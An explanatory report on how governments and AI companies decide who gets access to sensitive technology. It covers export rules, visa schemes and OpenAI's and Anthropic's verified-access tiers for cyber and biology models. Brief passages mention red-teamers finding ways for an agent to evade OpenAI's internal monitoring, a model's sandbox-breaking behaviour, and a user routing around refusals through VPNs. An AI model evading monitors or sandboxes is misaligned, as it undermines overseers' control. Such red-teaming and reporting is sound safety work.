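US law controls exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A company may need a licence to email a controlled design to China or to show it to a Chinese engineer in its California office. The second case counts because the regulations treat any release of controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's home country (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2000). The department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an Iranian-born engineer who became a Canadian counts as Canadian. The deemed export rule doesn't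 apply to US citizens or permanent residents, wherever they were born.

An employer can check a passport in a minute, but deciding whether the technology is controlled is difficult. The employer makes that decision itself, and if it concludes that it needs no licence, the government may never hear of the case.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) suggests how much this could hide. Between the 2004 and 2009 fiscal years, the US approved about 1.05 million visas for people from 13 countries of concern to work in fields such as engineering, computing and the life sciences. In the same period, the Commerce Department issued deemed export licences covering 3,178 people from those countries, or about one for every 330 visas. The gap doesn't measure violations, because many of the visa holders did no work involving anything controlled and so needed no licence. GAO recommended that the department examine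 a sample of visas to find out how many employers should have applied for a licence, but closed the recommendation as not implemented.

The department had also cut the number of overseas visa applications it screened for violations from 54,000 in 2001 to 150 in 2009, having switched from routine screening to following up leads. Over six years it fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for letting foreign nationals see controlled technology without permission. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that scientists, engineers and businessmen from countries of concern had gained such access, but the number of fines is almost no guide to how common this was.

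The department rarely refused employers who did apply. In 2001 it approved 822 of 825 requests. The licence served mainly to impose security conditions, such as keeping the employee away from other controlled work, but GAO found that the department had no programme to check whether employers met them. It had started one in the 2006 fiscal year and dropped it after 2007 for lack of money, and it later set up another. Some employers applied unnecessarily. The National Institutes of Health requested 37 licences on the department's advice, and officials spent 17 months processing them before telling the agency that it didn't need them.

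Licensing has since slowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 reports that the bureau, which runs the system for the Commerce Department, processed about 30,500 export applications of every kind in an average of 62 days, a pace the bureau calls expeditious. The average was 38 days in 2023, according to a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), which attributes the slowdown to the loss of about 20% of the department's staff. The bureau also completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, almost all of them to confirm what had happened to goods after shipment. Inspectors cannot check what an engineer has learned or whom he has told in the same way that they can find a machine tool in a warehouse.

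The US government has waived the nationality test even for advanced technology. In October 2022, as it tightened controls on chip exports to China, it exempted American companies from needing a licence to share certain advanced computing and chipmaking technology with Chinese nationals in the US, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. Nationality has also been used to restrict access to AI. In June 2026, foreign nationals were barred from using two models.

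### The Academic Technology Approval Scheme

Britain leaves less to the employer. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa, if their subject could help someone develop advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Citizens of some friendly countries are exempt. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022) lists the European Union, Switzerland, the US, Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. A Brazilian starting a doctorate in one of these subjects therefore needs a certificate, while a German starting the same doctorate in the same laboratory does not.

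Applications rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, according to the record of a January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Seema Malhotra, told MPs that officials decided about 98% of them within 30 working days, which leaves roughly 700 people a year waiting longer. She said complex cases can need extra security checks, some of which other parts of government control. The Foreign Office can therefore probably draw on information that neither the applicant nor the university supplied, unlike an American employer deciding whether to seek a licence.

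Outsiders cannot tell how well it uses this information. The government declined, on national security grounds, to say how many Chinese applicants it had approved and refused each year, according to Parallel Parliament. Without a refusal rate, universities can't estimate their applicants' chances when advising them, and nobody outside government can judge whether the exempt nationalities are the right ones. Even with one, outsiders couldn't be sure, because nobody can know what the rejected applicants would have done.

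Delays are easier to document. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the debate, represents the University of St Andrews, where some applicants had waited up to six months. A tenth of the university's ATAS students had their start dates disrupted. This can happen even if officials decide 98% of cases on time, because a student who applies late can get a decision within the Foreign Office's target but after term starts. The Russell Group, which represents Britain's research-intensive universities, had also told Chamberlain that researchers had gone to other countries and that large companies had pulled out of university projects because they could not wait. The universities have an interest in quicker decisions, and Chamberlain gave no count of the lost projects. She also described a Syrian academic at St Andrews who missed his father's funeral because leaving the country would have cancelled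 his application. Officials cleared him about two weeks after they learned of his situation.

### Proclamation 10043

In May 2020, President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the US if they have studied at, worked for, done research for or received money from an institution that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, which aims to put civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt, as is anyone whose field would not contribute to the strategy. The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) justifies the ban by asserting that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, to collect intellectual property.

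The proclamation does not name the institutions or fields it covers, so Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) had to make assumptions about both to estimate whom it would affect in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*. They assumed it covered 11 civilian universities under special US export restrictions, including the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which have long-standing ties to the Chinese arms industry. They also assumed it covered every field of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), because official lists of relevant technologies were so broad.

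They then used the universities' reports on where their graduates went to estimate that about 2,850 people from the 11 universities began further study in the US straight after graduating in 2019. Four of the universities, which account for almost half of this estimate, reported only the total number who went abroad, so the researchers assumed that 32% of those students had chosen the US, the average at the other universities. The estimate leaves out people who worked for a year or two first. Allowing for this, and for press reports that quoted unnamed officials, the researchers suggested that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27% of the Chinese students who start STEM graduate programmes in the US. They had low confidence in this range, and noted that the number would be much larger if officials included elite universities such as Tsinghua.

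Known refusals are fewer than the estimate. Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's website, reports that the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas by autumn 2020 and refused 1,964 applications in fiscal year 2021. It says the department's figures for the next year obscure the number. The low count does not prove that the estimate was wrong, because the pandemic had cut travel from China and some students from the 11 universities presumably did not bother to apply.

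A consular officer can verify a degree fairly easily, because Chinese universities issue transcripts and applicants need them to enrol. Funding and employment are harder to check. Zwetsloot and colleagues found no public data on Chinese students' past jobs or scholarships, and a student may not know who funded the laboratory where he worked. A degree is therefore the easiest of these ties to verify, but it is also the least informative. Sichuan University, one of the 11, had 15,257 graduates in 2019, and a literature student there shares an affiliation with someone who worked on radar. The exemption for harmless fields should protect the literature student, but it would not distinguish the radar specialist from a chemist at the same university who had never met anyone from the military. For this reason, the researchers recommended collecting data on departments and individual laboratories.

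The consequences can be severe for someone already in the US. The PIE News, which covers international education, describes a doctoral student who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return and had to continue her research remotely. Refusing her a visa could improve security only if she posed a risk, and even then she had already had access to an American laboratory.

In May 2025, the State Department announced a much broader policy. It would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", as quoted in *Rubio's new Chinese Exclusion Act*, an opinion piece opposing the policy. The party has about 100 million members, so a connection to it is even weaker evidence of the risk a student poses than a degree from Sichuan is.

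### AUKUS authorised users

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US, uses affiliation to grant access. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange many kinds of American defence technology without an export licence. By December 2025, more than 700 Australian and British organisations had joined the list of "authorised users", according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Naval Technology reported an earlier count of 344 in Australia and 98 in the UK, with 171 more British applications in progress.

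The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS authorised user community guidance note* (2024) describes how a British company joins. The ministry reviews the company and, if satisfied, nominates it to the State Department, which takes up to 60 days to do its own review. The company goes on the list only after both reviews. According to the note, both governments look particularly for the risk that the company will pass technology to unsuitable buyers.

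Certification is more credible here than it was for Soviet weapons scientists, because the British government often buys weapons from the companies it vouches for. It can inspect their premises and check their owners and their employees' security clearances. It also wants British companies to win American business, which gives it some reason to be lenient, but it would suffer too if one of them leaked submarine designs. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Community membership*, which covers an older defence trade treaty, lists examples of what a certifier can examine: foreign ownership or influence, the clearances of staff who need access, and whether the organisation has a secure facility.

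Organisations can change after they join. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, requires companies to re-verify a foreign facility's clearance every year (*Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*). Under AUKUS, a company must check the list of authorised users itself for removals. One company asked the State Department to announce removals publicly, and the department replied that the list was the official record. An exporter that checked in January might therefore miss a removal in March.

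The list also cannot identify a disloyal employee at a trustworthy company. The governments limit the damage by excluding some technology altogether. When the State Department compared three months of licence requests for Australia and the UK with its list of exclusions, it found that about 18% would still have needed a licence. For classified technology, it accepts British and Australian dual nationals under a separate exemption if they hold a clearance equivalent to "secret" or higher. In these cases, it relies on an investigation of the individual rather than on their second nationality.

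Early on, the scheme probably turned away or delayed some safe organisations. The British ministry gave priority to companies already approved under the older treaty, and then to those with other formal ties to it, so a small software company with no history of defence work had to wait, however careful it was.

### The case for using them

A government can pressure its citizens in ways it can't pressure foreigners. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and a student in a Boston laboratory whose parents live in Chengdu may find a request from the state hard to refuse. The risk does not depend on the student's character. An interview or a professor's reference could establish that someone is honest today, but not how they would respond to a threat against their family.

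The other advantage of these criteria is their lower cost. Britain could not afford full background investigations of 35,000 people a year, many of whom have spent their lives in countries that would not cooperate. Nationality and affiliation at least help investigators narrow down whom to examine. Malhotra also reminded MPs that sensitive knowledge "cannot be recovered" once someone has shared it, which is a reason to tolerate some false exclusions.

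Both the number of false exclusions and the argument for the proclamation depend on how much riskier the excluded group is, and nobody has measured that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 Chinese STEM graduate students from unlisted universities would pass on something harmful, and that the rate is ten times higher among those from listed universities. About 19,000 Chinese STEM graduate students start each year. If the proclamation excluded 4,000 of them, it would stop 40 harmful students and 3,960 harmless ones, while 15 harmful students would get in among the remaining 15,000. That would be a fairly effective filter, though it would exclude 99 harmless students for each harmful one. If the listed universities only doubled the risk, the same ban would stop eight harmful students and 3,992 harmless ones, and would miss almost two-thirds of the harmful ones.

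### The case against

These calculations assume that the other side does not adapt. A government that wants to place someone in an American laboratory can choose a graduate of an unlisted university, or first send its recruit to an unlisted one for a master's degree. The State Department is unlikely to publish its list because that would make evasion easier, but students and universities can infer much of it from refusals. An intelligence service can also test the list by trying different applicants, so secrecy mostly harms honest applicants, who cannot know whether a summer job will disqualify them.

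Deemed export rules also rest on the assumption that people take what they learn back to their home country. But about 90% of Chinese nationals who came to the US to study STEM subjects between 2000 and 2015 stayed to work, according to Georgetown University research cited by the public radio station WUTC (2025). Someone who stays can still send information abroad, but the US also loses most of a career's research by excluding that person. The share who stay may fall as the US becomes less welcoming, in which case the restrictions would help make the assumption true.

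The best-known attempt to find the harmful minority was the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to combat economic espionage. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in the initiative's cases, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial by then. Many of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial, so their cases can't be counted as failed prosecutions.

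The cases against academics are more revealing, because most of them concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than the theft of secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, four months later. Prosecutors had in effect treated an affiliation as the offence, when it was at most a sign that something else might be wrong. The official who ended the China Initiative said he had found no bias in individual prosecutions, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

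Rules that apply only to foreigners give a laboratory no protection against citizens on its staff. The initiative's most prominent conviction was of Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, whom a jury found guilty in December 2021 of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university and its recruitment programme. Neither a deemed export licence nor a visa check would have applied to him. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he was another American offender whom a nationality test would have passed. These two cases do not show that citizens are as risky as foreigners.

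### Weighing several indicators together

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs federal laboratories that host many foreign scientists, recommends a broader review. In November 2025 it published a revised guide for universities, companies and government agencies, *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025). The guide covers five situations: appointing a visiting researcher, travelling abroad, collaborating with foreign partners, answering foreign requests for products or services, and awarding research money. In each situation, reviewers work through a list of questions about the people and the project before they decide.

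The main addition in 2025 was a "risk determination matrix", a grid that helps reviewers turn their findings into an overall rating. The guide includes worked examples of high and medium ratings. It also includes the scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from basic principles to a system proven in use, because a foreign partner gains something different from a theory than from a nearly finished product. Reviewers can also choose from tiers of measures to reduce the risk, so an institution could accept a researcher but keep them away from one sensitive project.

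A matrix is better than a single proxy if each indicator adds separate evidence, but nationality and affiliation often overlap. A chemist who grew up in Harbin is likely to have a Chinese passport, a degree from a local university, a Chinese government scholarship and former classmates in the defence industry. A reviewer who adds these up may count four warnings, even though most of them follow from where the chemist grew up. Undisclosed funding or a false employment history would add much more evidence, because most people from Harbin have neither.

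Someone also has to decide how much each indicator should count. Insurers can set such weights from thousands of past claims, but a laboratory may have no confirmed thefts to learn from, so it has to use judgement. The matrix makes that judgement visible, and a rejected applicant's host can argue with a written rating more easily than with an unexplained refusal. Strouse and colleagues call their method a review, not an investigation. It can be an inexpensive first step before a formal background check, but reviewers who rely on CVs and public records will still miss carefully hidden ties.

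Other parts of the US government have moved towards simpler rules. A law passed in December 2024 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, starting in April 2025, unless the Energy Department grants a waiver. In September 2025, NASA cut off Chinese nationals with US visas from its buildings and computer networks, including some who were already working on its research as contractors or students. A bar with waivers is defensible for a weapons laboratory, where one mistake could be disastrous and few foreigners need to visit. A bar is harder to justify at NASA, which publishes much of its science and had already let these people in when they held the same nationality. A review of each person's work could have separated those near sensitive technology from those studying distant galaxies.

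## How do AI companies decide who may use models with dangerous capabilities?

AI companies mainly confirm who applicants are, then judge whether their work gives them a good reason to want the model. The companies can check a passport, business registration or professional certificate, but they mostly take applicants' word for what they plan to do and, in the case of organisations, how they supervise their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes of this kind in cybersecurity and biology, and both expanded or tightened their cybersecurity schemes during 2026.

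### Why the request is not enough

A company pays a penetration tester to break into its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. The tester may need an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A criminal could ask for the same code in the same words. The tester has the company's permission, but an AI model cannot confirm this from the request.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for organisations joining its cybersecurity scheme, includes a test that shows how access can change the model's response. The customer asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With access switched on, the model may build the exploit and show that a patched copy of the software resists it. Otherwise, it may refuse and offer to write a program that detects the flaw.

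Intent is just as hard to judge in biology. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic caught scientists or state-backed groups using its Claude models for risky research. In May 2026, a user with ties to a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Anthropic acknowledged that vaccine developers often use the same methods as someone engineering a pathogen. It did not name the scientists, in case publicity damaged legitimate research, which suggests it was not sure that all of them meant harm.

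A filter that sees only the text of a request must refuse some defenders or help some attackers. Evžen Wybitul's 2025 paper *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes that companies give dual-use outputs only to verified users. The schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic apply much the same idea. The paper's title overstates the case, though, because a company can verify a user's identity and still misjudge their purpose.

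### OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. In April it added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue makes several general-purpose models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch works. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks, including penetration testing and writing exploits, and gives access to models specialised for cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, for everyone below Red. Organisations with Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced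 of the specialised models.

An individual must be at least 18 and have a paid account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. Since October 2026, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device for signing in. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account, but it doesn't show whether the owner is trustworthy.

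Passing these checks does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion is unusual for an access programme because it concerns how much good a person could do rather than how likely they are to do harm. Of two equally honest applicants, OpenAI could prefer the one who maintains software that millions of people use. If every approval carries some risk, this makes sense because it produces more protection for the same risk, but it also favours people who are already well placed.

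Organisations instead fill in a form about their security work, and an outside company, Persona, verifies the business. OpenAI then carries out its own eligibility and suitability checks, but has published little about what these involve. A large contract does not guarantee access.

Some business customers have zero data retention, which limits what OpenAI keeps of their prompts and the model's answers. This protects commercial secrets but makes misuse harder to investigate. OpenAI therefore treats it separately from Daybreak approval, and customers who want both for GPT-6 Cyber generally have to add a system called Private Safety Processing. Customers also may not build Daybreak into products for their own clients. If they did, OpenAI would not know who was using the model.

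### OpenAI's biology schemes

In biology, OpenAI gives selected institutions special access through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Institutions need an existing contract with OpenAI and apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with turning biology into a weapon.

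Trusted Access for Biology Research covers OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, one of OpenAI's most capable biology models. Besides confirming identity and affiliation, OpenAI requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution also warrants that it has controls such as a way to report misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms.

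These terms give an institution good reasons to supervise its staff. Like the NIH rule that a senior researcher must answer for everyone using a dataset, they identify someone to hold responsible. The mission criterion is weaker. A request to work on a dangerous virus would look odd from a business school and normal from a virology institute, but the virology institute is also where someone could do the most with the answer. Bruce Ivins's anthrax research, for example, fitted his institute's mission. The criterion should catch impostors and people with no professional reason to ask, but it will seldom catch an insider.

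### Anthropic's chosen partners

Anthropic began by choosing which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

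Anthropic gave two reasons for being so selective. First, the partners' systems made up a very large share of what attackers could target, so fixing them would protect many other people. Second, the company lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June, that no developer it knew of had built them. By then the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

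Anthropic now releases its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Organisations that need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

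The life sciences programme was developed with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. At that point, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the version before the current one. Anthropic has published much more about its cybersecurity criteria than about its life sciences criteria.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of cybersecurity access with three. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can apply for each level and what they must prove.

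**Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Both types of applicant describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit writing, and only organisations can apply. A company with its own testing team must show that it has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a scheme that has paid people to report flaws for at least a year. It must also show the team's skill through professional certifications, published work or a redacted report of a past test. A specialist testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public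 catalogue of known software flaws. A small firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has caused delays.

**Specialized Access** is for the few teams authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier in depth with the US government. The original Glasswing members are moving to it.

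Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is a real attempt at verification, and Anthropic can use public registers, which the State Department did not have for Soviet weapons designers.

Seniority barely matters in these rules. A 24-year-old with a testing certificate counts as much towards a firm's application as its founder does. Anthropic does use seniority for its Claude team plan for scientists. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, only a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research group) or someone of equivalent standing can register. The plan offers discounted access to ordinary models, so a mistake about who qualifies would cost little besides money.

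### What is checked and what is only stated

The table combines the two companies' main criteria.

| Criterion | What the company can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Individual's identity | Government ID, sometimes a live selfie | That nobody else will benefit from the access |
| Organisation's identity | Registration and business details | That everyone who uses the access works on what the application describes |
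| Security skill | Certifications, accreditations and CVE credits | The size of the testing team |
| Permission to attack a system | Sometimes a redacted contract or report | That the owner has authorised each test |
| Trustworthiness of staff | Little | That the employer does background checks and watches for insider threats |
| Account security | Hardware keys, sign-in settings and the lifetime of access keys | That staff use only devices the organisation controls |
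| Biological purpose | Whether the stated work fits the institution | What the user will do with the results |

The companies check most thoroughly what their own software can observe. Anthropic asks applicants for Defense Access to attest that they replace their access keys at least every seven days, and on its developer platform it also enforces this by refusing keys that last longer. It cannot enforce background checks this way. For Red Team Access, the employer attests that it does the checks, and the employer can later add other members of the named team, up to 75 people, without a new application.

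IPP also relied on institute directors to vouch for their staff, and the directors stood to gain from doing so, as a testing firm does now. But the firm has more to lose from vouching for the wrong person, because a malicious employee could ruin it and it could lose its access over a breach of the terms. Whether it checks its staff carefully will depend partly on how likely it thinks Anthropic is to find out.

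Evidence of skill also differs in how much it shows about character. An offensive security certificate proves that someone can break into systems, an ability that skilled criminals also have. A CVE credit is better evidence of willingness to follow the rules, because the finder usually reported the flaw to the software's maker instead of selling or using it. One credit is still weak evidence, since a patient attacker could report a minor flaw to earn it, and AI models have made flaws much easier to find.

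Carter and Butchello's framework for biological AI tools, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in 2026, sets stricter checks for more dangerous tools. The strictest include contacting a second person who knows the project. AI companies' tiers also become stricter as the danger increases, but usually don't require contacting a second person. Anthropic accepts a client reference from a small testing firm as one of several alternatives. OpenAI can ask a biology applicant for further documents, but its published requirements do not include talking to a colleague. Calling a colleague would take little effort compared with the harm that a false biology applicant could do, and it would test the applicant's stated purpose, which is the weakest part of the application.

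### Choosing a few or verifying many

Anthropic started with a few dozen organisations and widened the group. OpenAI started with identity checks that any individual could attempt, then added stricter tiers. By late 2026 the two companies had similar systems, with quick checks for modest access and slower checks for access to capabilities that can be used in attacks.

Choosing a few organisations lets an AI company look at each one closely. The company also needs no general rule about who deserves access, since it can start with the organisations whose software matters most. But an organisation the size of Microsoft has many thousands of engineers, so choosing it determines very little about who will use the model. Most potential victims of a cyberattack, such as regional hospitals, are also not well known enough to expect to be chosen.

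Verifying many applicants helps the hospital, and OpenAI justifies its approach by saying that its checks, together with its other safeguards, let it offer riskier capabilities to "a broader community of defenders". It also says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which leaves no time for anything like a security clearance. The lower tiers are therefore safe only if the capabilities they unlock are not very dangerous, or if the company can spot misuse afterwards.

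AI companies gain power over the security industry whichever method they use to decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage. A testing firm that waits two months for approval may lose clients to one that was approved earlier. The AI companies also sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in who else can use their best models. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for large projects like Glasswing in the medium term. Such a body would have less reason to favour its own customers, but it would need the same evidence about applicants, which would have the same gaps.

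A company has less need to vet users if it restricts what they can do. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security to have Mythos 5.2 scan their software for flaws without joining the verification programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes similar plans for tools made by other security companies. The rules for these outside tools bar customers from directing the model or seeing its raw output. A dishonest customer could still learn something from a list of flaws, but much less than from a model that writes exploits on request. Such restrictions work well for routine defence but badly for research, where nobody knows in advance what the user will need to ask.

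### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need separate treatment because their job is to find out how dangerous a model is. They often need access to it before release and with its safeguards removed. The UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

Evaluators can get deeper access than any ordinary customer. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that the institute tested both OpenAI models with their safeguards off. Each took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI keeps some safeguards on even for Daybreak Red customers, so the institute tested the models in a form that OpenAI would not sell. Evaluators sometimes get access to a company's internal systems as well. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's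 Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several ways for an agent to evade it.

The company being tested largely decides which evaluators get access. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company commissioned two organisations to attack Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, alongside automated tests by the firm Gray Swan. Anthropic also named safety testers among its priorities for expanding Glasswing, but it has not set out criteria for evaluators as detailed as its list of certificates and registrations for penetration testers. Reputation seems to matter most, along with formal standing as a government institute.

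Companies have good reason to keep the group of evaluators small, because a model without safeguards is especially dangerous to share. But the usual argument for strictness is weaker for evaluators than for customers. If a company wrongly turns away a customer, it loses a sale and a defender loses a tool, whereas if it wrongly turns away a critical evaluator, the public may never learn about a danger and the company may avoid some embarrassment. The company therefore has a conflict of interest that it doesn't have with other applicants. Involving a government institute reduces this problem, because a company can't drop an institute as easily as it can drop a contractor.

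### Who is left out

Neither company's guidance for applicants gives a refusal rate, so the number of people wrongly excluded is unknown. The rules do show which people are most likely to be wrongly excluded.

Independent researchers cannot apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access as individuals, however skilled they are. A freelance penetration tester with 15 years of experience could register a business, but under Anthropic's rules for small firms would then have to wait a year and find a second certified tester, unless they had a CVE credit or an accreditation in the firm's name. OpenAI's biology schemes offer no way to apply without an institution. Some of these restrictions are defensible, because an organisation has more to lose and can supervise its people. But independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix, and Anthropic and OpenAI both name them among the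 people their lower tiers are meant to help.

Junior staff can use their employer's approval, so they do better than they would under a rule based on rank. But students and recent graduates looking for a first job have no employer to apply through, and they have had less time to earn CVE credits or give conference talks.

People in poorer countries face obstacles that have little to do with their honesty. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI tells people who are ineligible for this reason that it cannot approve them under its current verification requirements. A hardware key and a paid plan are minor expenses in London but may not be in Dhaka, and certification exams cost far more. Carter and Butchello warned that judging biologists by their institution and publications disadvantages poorer countries, and relying on familiar certificates probably has the same effect in cybersecurity.

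An applicant who fails OpenAI's identity check cannot find out why, because support staff are not allowed to give details of the checks, and they cannot override the result either. Secrecy makes the system harder to game, but an honest person whose name differs between two documents may never learn what to fix. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days with stronger evidence, which takes it little effort and presumably lets in some people it had turned away for poor paperwork.

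OpenAI has also had to revoke approvals after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It removed the affected individuals' access to Daybreak Blue and asked them to reapply. It apologized but did not guarantee that they would be approved again. The fault may have let in some people whom a working check would have rejected, in which case honest users lost access along with them.

Better filters reduce the number of people who need special access. In September 2026, Anthropic began letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits, and said its new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms. Fable 5.2 then cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% in early testing, and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, improving the filter spared more defenders from being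 blocked than approving applications faster could have.

### Access that leaks

People the company never approved can still get access. An account holder can sell it, someone can steal it, or an employee can secretly run a friend's request. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to pass on access without permission, but they can enforce this only if someone notices a breach.

People do resell access to AI models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, some attackers used cheap open models and others used illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Much of the resold access may have been to ordinary accounts, which are far more numerous and need less vetting, so this is not evidence that Daybreak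 or Anthropic's programme leaked. It does show that a market exists, and accounts that can be used to write exploits should fetch a higher price there.

Hardware keys make resale less convenient, because the seller has to hand over a physical object or stay involved in signing in, but they do not stop a seller who takes requests by message and sends back the answers. For organisations, OpenAI by default accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has registered. This makes a stolen access key much less useful to an outsider, but it does not stop an insider who is already on a registered network. The companies have to look for these kinds of misuse in how people use the model after they are admitted, which is one reason both are reluctant to give up data retention.

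Determined groups can also get around checks on ordinary accounts by opening many of them. Anthropic says that rival developers who train their own models on Claude's answers to copy its abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Faking thousands of government IDs and live selfies would be much harder, so identity checks probably do more against this kind of mass abuse than against a single careful impostor.

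### Open-weight models

A company cannot control who uses a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model without an account and try to remove its safeguards. An access scheme can therefore keep a capability from people who would misuse it at most until open models have the same capability.

The best open models are only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that estimate also held for Mythos Preview, open models would have caught up with it by about November 2026, seven months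 after Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. The gap to the versions reserved for verified users may be somewhat longer, because both estimates compare open models with closed ones in general.

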